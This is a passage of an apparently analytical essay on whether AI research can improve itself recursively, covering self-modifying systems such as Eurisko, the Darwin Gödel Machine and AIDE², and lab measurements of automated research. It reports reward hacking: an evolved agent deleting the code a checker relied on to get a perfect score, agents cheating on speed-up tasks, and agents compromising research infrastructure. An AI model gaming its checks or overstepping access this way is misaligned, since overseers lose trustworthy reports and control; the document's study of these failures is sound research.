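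Ord notes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades, improving the main training run takes months, and redesigning a scaffold can take seconds. But the shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold might make some progress, but Ord thinks it would soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

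This seems right for scaffolds, but less certain for post-training, which does change the model. A lab could make dozens of small updates between two large runs, so the next large run could begin with better researchers. The short loops would speed up the long one without replacing it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no direct evidence of how much slow processes such as training would hold back progress, and that it is unclear how much the workarounds can achieve.

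### Work that has to happen in order

Extra machines are most useful when they can all work at the same time. Besides the difficulty of coordinating so many researchers, Trammell points to what he calls serial depth, meaning that parts of an experiment have to wait for the results of earlier parts. In training, for instance, each adjustment of the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so a run of a million eight-second adjustments would take about three months. A lab with more chips can run more experiments side by side, but Trammell argues that only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each one.

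A lab also can't avoid this by trying every possible model at once. Even if a model had 10 trillion weights that could each take only two values, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models. Storing them all with today's technology would require a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

Whole research projects also have serial depth. If a project consists of five week-long experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before, it takes at least five weeks however many researchers work on it. Machines that run continuously can remove the nights and weekends between experiments, but to finish in less than five weeks they have to shorten the experiments or run fewer of them. Trammell accepts that AI researchers may develop better judgement about what to try much faster than people do. A researcher who needed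 only three of the five experiments would finish two weeks earlier.

### Dangerous speed without a singularity

Ord warns that even without singular growth, progress could become dangerously fast if AI only multiplied its speed by a constant. If human researchers alone would reach ability *A*(*t*) after *t* years, a tenfold speed-up would change this to *A*(10*t*). The curve would have the same shape, but each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

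Safety research, decisions inside companies and society's understanding of the technology might not speed up nearly as much. Each new model could be a larger jump from the last, which would leave fewer chances to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. The leading lab could also become much harder to catch, because a rival three months behind would be missing two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

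Round-the-clock work alone would not produce a tenfold speed-up. In the example of three months' research and three months' training, it made the cycle only 1.6 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, the lab would have to shorten the six-month cycle to about 18 days, achieve ten times as much in each cycle, or do some of both. For example, it could shorten the cycle to six and a half weeks and achieve two and a half times as much in each one.

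## Whether machines can rewrite what makes them capable

Machines that work around the clock can try more improvements, but only self-programming could make them better at finding improvements. Researchers have built self-programming systems since the early 1980s, and many improved. It is much harder to show that their improvements made further improvement easier, as the old argument for a feedback loop toward superintelligence requires.

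### Eurisko and the Gödel machine

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko in the early 1980s as a collection of rules of thumb. One might suggest looking at extreme cases of a promising idea, and another generalising a rule that had worked a few times. Eurisko stored its rules in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a rule could edit other rules or even itself. Each rule had a numerical "worth" that rose when the rule contributed to something useful, and the program spent more time on rules with a high worth.

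Eurisko's best-known success was in a war game in which players designed a fleet of spaceships on a fixed budget. The program simulated battles between designs overnight, and Lenat looked through the results in the morning and steered the search. Its fleet won the American national tournament in 1981 and, after the organisers changed the rules, again in 1982. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%.

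Eurisko could test fleets reliably in simulated battles, but its worth numbers were a poor measure of its rules. Lenat at first couldn't see why one new rule had risen almost to the highest possible worth. He found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable discovery. The rules could edit the whole program, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat had to put a small part of the code out of their reach. Eurisko always needed his guidance. Lenat came to think that such programs needed far more general knowledge, and he spent the following decades entering it by hand.

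The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, relies on proofs rather than fallible scores. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can change any of its own code, but only after proving that the change would help. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, initial code and goal. One part searches for proofs while the rest does its ordinary work. A valid proof has to show that making the change now is better than leaving the code alone and continuing to search for a better change.

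Such proofs exist for some narrow changes. For example, a programmer can prove that a faster sorting routine always gives the same output as the old one. But to prove that giving itself a new tool for running tests will help, a coding agent would need a formal description of its language model, the tasks it will meet and how the model will react to the tool. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that a testing tool designed for one setup may confuse an agent that works in another.

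A better theorem prover would not solve this problem, because it would still lack true premises to reason from. A proof about a simplified world guarantees an improvement only in that world. Proof is also limited in principle. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic leaves some true statements without a proof, and "this change would help" may be one of them.

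### An archive of coding agents

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a single coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks, and adds it to the archive only if it can still edit code. The system is most likely to pick agents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any agent in the archive.

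Only the scaffold changes in this process. The language models stayed frozen, and the main one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dates from 2024.

On SWE-bench, where agents fix real problems in existing Python software, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. One useful change let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made it try a task several times and choose the best attempt. The run took about two weeks and produced an agent about as good as the best open one designed by people, but worse than the best commercial ones.

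Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one part removed or changed, both on SWE-bench and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The system always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
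| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

SWE-bench performance rose by 19 points even when the starting agent wrote every modification. Letting the improved agents modify themselves added another 11. The archive mattered even more. Without it, the system made almost no progress, because one bad change left a worse agent to make the next. Even the best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents.

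Whether an agent's capability comes more from its scaffold or its model depends on the task. On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved only 19% of the tasks, while the evolved agent solved 59.5%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, by contrast, evolving the scaffold raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7% with OpenAI's o3-mini, but putting Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the starting agent raised it to 35.6%. The evolved scaffold then added only 1.2 points.

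### Changes that reach the model's training

AlphaEvolve improves programs that its developer, Google DeepMind, uses elsewhere, but it does not change its own code. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which language models propose direct changes to a program. Automatic evaluators run and score each new version, and the best ones become the starting points for further changes.

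AlphaEvolve improved a program that helps train Gemini, Google's family of language models. Google DeepMind (2025) notes that these include the models AlphaEvolve itself runs on, which closes the feedback loop. According to Google Cloud, AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which cut training time by 1%. It also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centres, which freed 0.7% of the company's computing resources, and more efficient arithmetic circuits for Google's next AI chips.

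The gap between 23% and 1% is another case of Amdahl's law. The figures imply that this code took up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved about 5%. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but it shortens a three-month training run by less than a day. If each new model brought another 1% saving, it would take 69 models to halve the training time. The figures also don't show that a Gemini model trained slightly faster is better at finding the next saving.

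A more direct approach is to let an agent run the training. Chen and colleagues describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that handled all the post-training of a model with 30 billion weights. Over several weeks and four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep, with no person involved. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000. People had still set the objective and the range of changes the system could try.

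This shows that a machine can change a model's weights through a long series of its own decisions. Four rounds are too few to tell whether such changes keep building on one another, and a result just below the best human entry does not show that the machine can go beyond what people already know how to do.

### Eight days of rewriting

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, controlled the conditions more tightly. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two agents. The inner agent receives a program and a way to measure its performance, and edits the program until its budget runs out. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier inner agents and rewrites the best one. The tasks included training small models, designing algorithms for combinatorial puzzles and improving the scaffolds of other agents.

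Every inner agent had the same dollar budget for using its language model and running its solutions, so a rewrite couldn't win just by spending more, as some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes might have. The system graded each agent's solutions on data withheld from the agent.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The inner agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The outer agent, which Weco's staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749, so the inner agent's higher grade depended partly on the staff's work. Two further runs produced two and four accepted rewrites.

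The original inner agent always built on its best solution so far. The final one divided its effort among five approaches, such as cautious editing and aggressive rewriting, and regularly tried a new approach on its best solution. It also replaced the full record of its work with short summaries, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks and left more money for experiments. These are sensible engineering changes, but another new rule, meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution with a lucky score, never changed a choice when the researchers replayed it on other tasks.

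The gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. One of them, changing the core of a weather model to make its forecasts more accurate, was unlike anything the system had worked on before. The final agent matched or beat the staff's agent on all four. But the version from step 47 beat the final agent on two of them, so the last two accepted rewrites had raised the grade without making the agent better at everything.

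The system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which shows steady progress but no acceleration. The lack of acceleration isn't evidence against a feedback loop, because the outer agent never changed and the models were frozen. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-revision levels off whenever the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed.

### Whether a better agent is a better improver

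The decisive test is to give the original improver and the improved one the same agent to work on and the same amount of compute. If the improved one makes more progress, the system has become better at making improvements. If the starting agents or the compute differed, the improved one might do better only because its agent was easier to improve or because it could try more things.

The Darwin Gödel Machine came close to this test. It reached 50% on SWE-bench when the improved agents wrote the modifications, and 39% when the starting agent wrote them all. Both versions ran for 80 rounds, but they didn't necessarily use the same amount of compute, because an agent that has learned to make several attempts at each modification uses more per round. Coding is also a special case, because an agent that gets better at coding tasks automatically gets better at rewriting code.

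In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two skills. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that makes modifications, and it can rewrite both. The researchers first let hyperagents improve at predicting which research papers a conference would accept and at designing rewards for training a simulated robot. They then froze the part that makes modifications and had it improve an agent for a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

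After 50 rounds, the evolved improvers had raised the grading score from 0 to 0.630, while the original improver was still at 0. Improvers from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the first two tasks also stayed at about 0. To check that the gain did not come from the task-solving part, Zhang and colleagues transferred each part separately. The part that makes modifications produced a gain of 0.620, and the task-solving part only 0.100. The changes the evolved improvers had made to themselves included adding a memory for lessons from earlier rounds and a record of which changes had worked.

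This is the best evidence so far that a system can learn to improve in a way that carries over to a new subject. But the starting score of 0 exaggerates the gain, because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format and part of the improvement came from fixing that. The advantage also faded as the hyperagents kept rewriting both parts. After 200 rounds, those with the earlier experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment clearly showed a head start, but not a lasting increase in the speed of improvement. There may have been little room left to improve, since a specialised grader designed by people scored 0.670.

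Srikanth and colleagues ran the test on AIDE² and called it the ignition test. They used the evolved inner agent from step 47 as the outer agent and compared it with the staff's agent in the same role. Each had 50 steps to improve the same inner agent, and the researchers ran each version three times. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the staff's agent. The evolved agent approached its final grade after about 20 steps instead of 40, so it may have been the faster improver, but three runs are too few to tell. More runs would have cost too much because each data point requires a complete self-improvement run.

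Another result is positive but much narrower. A neural network can learn to act as an *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which such networks started with random weights, trained one another and, once they had improved, sped up their own training. The improved system did the improving in this case, but an optimizer doesn't choose the data, design the model or decide what to try next.

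An agent's own score does not reliably predict how well its descendants will do. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the systems in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore chooses which agents to modify by how well all their descendants perform. This is a better target for a self-improving system, but the search takes longer to judge because an agent's usefulness may not show until several generations later.

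Broader surveys reach similar conclusions. A second survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce the next ones, but that nobody has yet established reliable acceleration. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in virtual worlds or control robots, finds that most systems improve themselves but few improve the process of improvement. Even a clear success in the decisive test would establish only one turn of the loop. For progress to accelerate, each improved system would have to be better at making improvements than the last, by enough to make up for the growing difficulty of finding them.

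### A loop improves whatever its score measures

All these systems keep the changes that score best, so they also select for errors in the score. Suppose 100 rewrites are all as good as the original agent, and luck typically moves a score up or down by one point. The highest-scoring rewrite will then seem about 2.5 points better than the original. If the system accepts it, every later rewrite builds on a change that achieved nothing. The system might also reject a rewrite that is really two points better in favor of one that was only lucky.

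The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot results show this kind of inflation. The starting agent solved about 14% of both the 50 tasks used in the search and the full benchmark. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Most of the gain therefore carried over to the full benchmark, though the search had made it look larger.

Running more tests averages out luck, but it doesn't average out a flaw that an agent can exploit, because the search keeps finding it. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop agents from pretending to use tools, as when a model writes that it has run some tests and that they all passed. Their checking program detected this by looking for special markers in the agent's output. One evolved agent achieved a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, which left the program nothing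 to detect. An honest solution scored 1.67 out of 2, so it would have ranked below the cheating one. The researchers had hidden the checking program from the agents, and found that such cheating was more common when they didn't.

This is essentially what Eurisko's rule did when it added its name to other rules' discoveries. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine, has also seen agents find shortcuts around their constraints, and changes that passed benchmarks but failed in real use. The company treats these failures as the central engineering problem of recursive self-improvement.

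Cheating can fall as selection continues. Srikanth and colleagues tested their agents on writing fast code for AI chips, a task outside the selection benchmark, and checked whether the measured speed-ups survived in real training programs. The original agent cheated on 55% of these tasks, the final one on 32% and the staff's agent on 39%. The hidden grading probably helped, since a trick that worked only on the visible score would not have improved an agent's grade. One accepted rewrite repaired a broken scoring program instead of exploiting it. But 32% is still a high rate for an agent that is supposed to produce the next generation's tools.

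Letting a model judge its own work takes fewer resources but is less reliable. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers ten times without outside information. The amount of change between revisions fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had already written. A single outside check in the third round was enough to make their revisions more substantial again. When a model's own confidence helps determine its reward during training, the errors it is most confident about get the strongest reinforcement.

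Correct scores do not guarantee lasting progress either. In one set of coding experiments, the reward depended on whether the model's programs worked, yet its success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. A self-improving system therefore needs a stable training method as well as accurate scoring.

The need for a judge also affects which abilities improve first. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examined 45 recent systems and found that 69% improved against a target that a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key. The paper also counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields and ranked the fields by how hard their work is to check. The five levels, from easiest to hardest, are automatic tests, simulations, reproduction of published results, laboratory measurements and expert judgement. All but two of the loops were in the three easiest levels.

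Lack of knowledge does not explain this pattern, since models did about as well on factual questions in law, economics, history, philosophy and clinical medicine as in many of the fields that have loops. But no automatic test can determine whether a legal argument is persuasive or a historical interpretation is sound. The count partly reflects what researchers choose to study, because experiments on easily checked tasks are also cheap. Even so, it supports Chalmers's worry that a self-amplifying capacity may leave other important capacities behind.

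One response is to improve the judge along with the agent. Chen and colleagues found at least five groups of researchers who independently took this approach in 2026, for example by training a model to check answers or by letting the tests evolve together with the programs. Nobody knows yet whether this solves the problem, because something still has to evaluate the judge. A-Evolve-Training offers some encouragement. Partway through its run, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results stayed the same. The system detected the mismatch and began to treat a high internal score as a warning sign, which it could do only because it had an external score for comparison.

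The hardest part of research to score is the choice of what to work on. A system can measure its progress correctly and still pursue a question that is no longer worthwhile. Current models are poor judges even of proposals that somebody else has written. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which twelve leading models assessed 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had already rated, and the models were consistently too optimistic. A laboratory that let them choose its experiments would spend scarce computing time on weak ideas.

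## How much of AI research still needs people

People still control several steps in AI research, including choosing what to work on. The old argument's first premise, that machines can do every step, is false as long as one essential step needs a person. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much of the work their systems do, and METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic examining its records.

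### Counting lines, tasks and hours

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code the company merged in May 2026. This counts lines in the production codebase that Anthropic could trace to Claude. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The true share may be higher than the reported one, because the tracing has gaps and the remaining lines include code that ordinary programs generate. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more by also counting scripts and experimental code.

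Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges. That number was flat from 2021 to 2024, but by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

Neither number measures who decided what the code should do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index in September 2026 that comes closer to measuring this. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each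 type and how much of the work AI did, and a separate Claude judge assigned the type an automation level.

Epoch AI's scale for AI involvement in a task runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. Chan and colleagues report that the share of work done at AL4 rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

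A rise of 25 percentage points in five months is very fast, even if the index is rough. The index's main weakness is that Claude does the grading, so any tendency to overrate its own independence would inflate the result. The index also measures a share of the work without accounting for its importance. If the 26% is mostly routine jobs, the lab could depend on its staff nearly as much as before.

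OpenAI measures running time instead. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that until June, the company's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every one worked by a human. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. These figures measure effort rather than output, since an agent that runs for eight hours may finish a week's work or nothing.

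OpenAI also aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and says it has met that goal. An intern in this sense can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says even this system would work under human supervision, so reaching the goal would not establish the first premise.

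### How long a task machines can finish

METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 managed software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve hours a year after that. The later Claude Mythos Preview managed at least 16 hours, close to the longest that METR's tasks could measure. According to Anthropic, horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, compared with every seven months before. METR has also reported that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

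If the four-month pace continued, AI could complete a project of 1,000 working hours, or about six months, about two years after Mythos Preview. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations with a similar result, in which AI automates months-long AI research projects by mid-2028.

A model that succeeds half the time is still far from working without people, though. A researcher who gives it ten tasks at the limit of its horizon should expect about five failures, and a person or another system has to find them. Automatic tests will catch only some. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*, a March 2026 study by Whitfill, Wu and two co-authors at METR, is about this problem. A proposed change to a program, called a pull request or PR, can pass every automatic test and still be one that the program's maintainers would reject.

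Records of everyday work show how much help agents still get. OpenAI found that its agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July 2026. But researchers stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At Anthropic, Claude completed 76% of sessions on the most open-ended engineering tasks in May without needing correction, up from about 26% six months earlier. In one session, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the cause, finishing in two hours what Anthropic estimates would normally take two to three days.

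The two results are not directly comparable because OpenAI sorted tasks by length and Anthropic sorted them by how open-ended they were. Both companies relied on an AI to decide what counted as success. The results suggest that people step in less often than they used to, but neither shows people dropping out of the work entirely.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

People often confuse three quantities: the increase in a lab's code output, how much faster its staff think they work, and how much faster its models improve. The published figures for Anthropic in 2026 are about eight times, four times and two times, respectively.

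Writing code is only part of AI research. If a researcher spends a quarter of the week on it, even instant code speeds up the week's work by only a third. Some of the extra code is also worth less than what people wrote before. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The clean-up was useful, but it didn't save the lab four years of work, because nobody would have spent that long on it.

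Quality is another reason to discount the number. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, code written with AI is generally sloppier and less reliable, and more often nobody, including the AI, quite understands how it works. The essay adds that this is not catastrophic in much of AI research, where experiments tend to be small and self-contained. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

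Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold figure would imply if each line of code were as good and as concise as before. Under standard economic assumptions, he found that coding agents alone would have more than doubled a researcher's total useful output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the condition about quality is hard to meet.

The figure of four comes from a March 2026 poll. Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with its Mythos Preview model, compared with having no AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower.

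Self-reported speedups from AI warrant caution. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took about 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are now obsolete, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems, but developers could easily still be misjudging how much AI helps them.

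METR tried to repeat the trial, but reported in February that more and more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those developers are probably the ones AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

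Surveys have become more important because experiments are so difficult. Reporting on its own survey in May, METR (2026) still considered surveys useful because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. However, it could not determine how exaggerated the answers were. It urged companies to define carefully what they ask about. "How much faster did you finish?" and "How much more was your work worth?" can have very different answers when AI makes it easy to do things of little value.

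METR had been more critical of an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic used in February to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence either way because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence.

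### From faster staff to faster progress

Even an accurate measure of staff productivity wouldn't show how much faster the models improve, because experiments also need chips and time. Anthropic had calculated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly a fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and guesses that speeding up the staff about fivefold would be enough. If so, a true fourfold gain would nearly double the pace of progress.

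METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best attempt to measure progress directly. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the method. METR's team interviewed about fifteen staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

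The calculation behind this uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. One possible reason for the gap is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

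METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, and other changes would account for the rest. The guess is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

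Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

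The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. The company crosses it when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed their early-warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment.

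Progress may have doubled even though none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. This supports the weaker version of the first premise, that AI research can accelerate as long as people's share of it keeps shrinking, but it does not show that the share will reach zero.

### What people still do

People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share.

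Anthropic has tested Claude on smaller choices, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. Claude saw only the work up to that point and was asked what it would do next. Another Claude, which knew how the session had turned out, judged whether Claude's step or the researcher's was better. The best Claude model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This sample favored Claude, because the researcher had chosen badly every time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. In an even mix of the two, the April model would win roughly 42% of the time, which is good enough for a useful second opinion but not for replacing the researcher.

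**Deciding what counts as success.** In another Anthropic project, from April, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and it took further work to find out how much the score was worth. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

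The hardest debugging still needs people. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. People are already doing less of the easier debugging. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with broken experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life".

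People may want to keep some decisions for themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. A machine could perhaps make that decision, but a company might reasonably refuse to let it. Requiring a person to decide would still interrupt the loop, but this would be the company's choice rather than a limit of the machine, and a competitor could choose differently.

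Anthropic argues that the missing judgement may matter less than it seems. Big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is already very good at this work. On the company's standard test of speeding up a small training program, its models improved from about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. This is a strong argument that research can accelerate without machines that have good judgement, but a weaker one that the acceleration would last, since a lab could use up the improvements its existing ideas allow and then have to wait for a person to think of something new.

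### How fast the human share is shrinking

In Anthropic's index, the share of work at AL4 rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If it followed the usual S-shaped curve, it would pass 90% in January 2027. Two data points are far too few to rely on, however, and the remaining tasks are presumably harder to automate. OpenAI expects these tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and to become the important bottlenecks.

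People would also still be supervising at AL4. If the share at that level rose from 26% to 90%, researchers' daily work would change, but the loop would still depend on them. AL5 is the level that matters for the first premise, and its share is still zero, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

### What would show that people are no longer needed

Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring labs to report what fraction of research contributions AI produces and how the labs divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI. Those figures would show how much of the research had been automated, but a lab that spent very little on people could still depend on a few of them.

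A lab could directly test how much AI research still needs people by letting its AI run a full development cycle, from choosing the ideas to evaluating the finished model. Staff could stop the AI for safety but not steer it. An ordinary team with the same chips and the same AI would run a second cycle in parallel. If the two models were equally good, people would have added nothing. The lab would then have to repeat the test with the new model in charge, because the AI might have relied on a backlog of human ideas in the first cycle.

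Labs are unlikely to risk their main training runs soon to test how much AI research still needs people, but they could start with small models or single decisions. For example, they could choose at random whether a person or the AI picks the next experiment, and compare what the experiments achieve. Without such a comparison, it would be unclear whether researchers were intervening less because the agents no longer made mistakes or because there was too much work for anyone to check.

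## Whether discoveries outpace rising difficulty and scarce computing power

A laboratory that no longer needed people could still slow down, because each discovery might be harder to make than the last and the machines would still need chips and data. The old argument's second premise is that gains in ability outpace the rising difficulty, and its third is that compute and data do not run short. These premises are hard to test separately because most of the evidence comes from years when AI companies were also buying far more chips.

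### More researchers for the same progress

Ideas get harder to find in other industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with results in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. As Chan and colleagues summarise it, these fields needed substantially more research labour over time to keep progressing at the same rate.

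This is strong evidence against a runaway driven by a fixed human staff, but it doesn't determine the returns to research effort, *r*. Suppose a field's research staff grows by 5% a year. If its products improve by 35% a year, *r* is about 6. If they improve by 1.5% a year, *r* is about 0.3. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, because both fields need ever more people to keep up their pace. But if the products could do the research themselves, progress would accelerate in the first case and slow down in the second.

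### Estimates from the history of AI

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and results by existing estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance had fallen.

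The central estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles with each doubling of research effort run from about 1.2 to 1.9. For computer vision, the estimate is 1.26, which means that each doubling of effort made the software about 2.4 times as efficient. For language models it is 1.89, or about 3.7 times as efficient. Once AI does the research, any value above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate, and all the central estimates exceed that.

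However, the 90% intervals are wide, running from 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The interval for reinforcement learning also includes values below 1. One reason is that Ho and Whitfill had only a single average growth rate for each field's software. They had to assume steady progress, although they suspect it sped up when companies began training models to reason before answering.

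Counting papers is also a poor way to measure effort, because ideas move between fields. For example, language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip layers of the network. That idea owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language-model papers leaves out.

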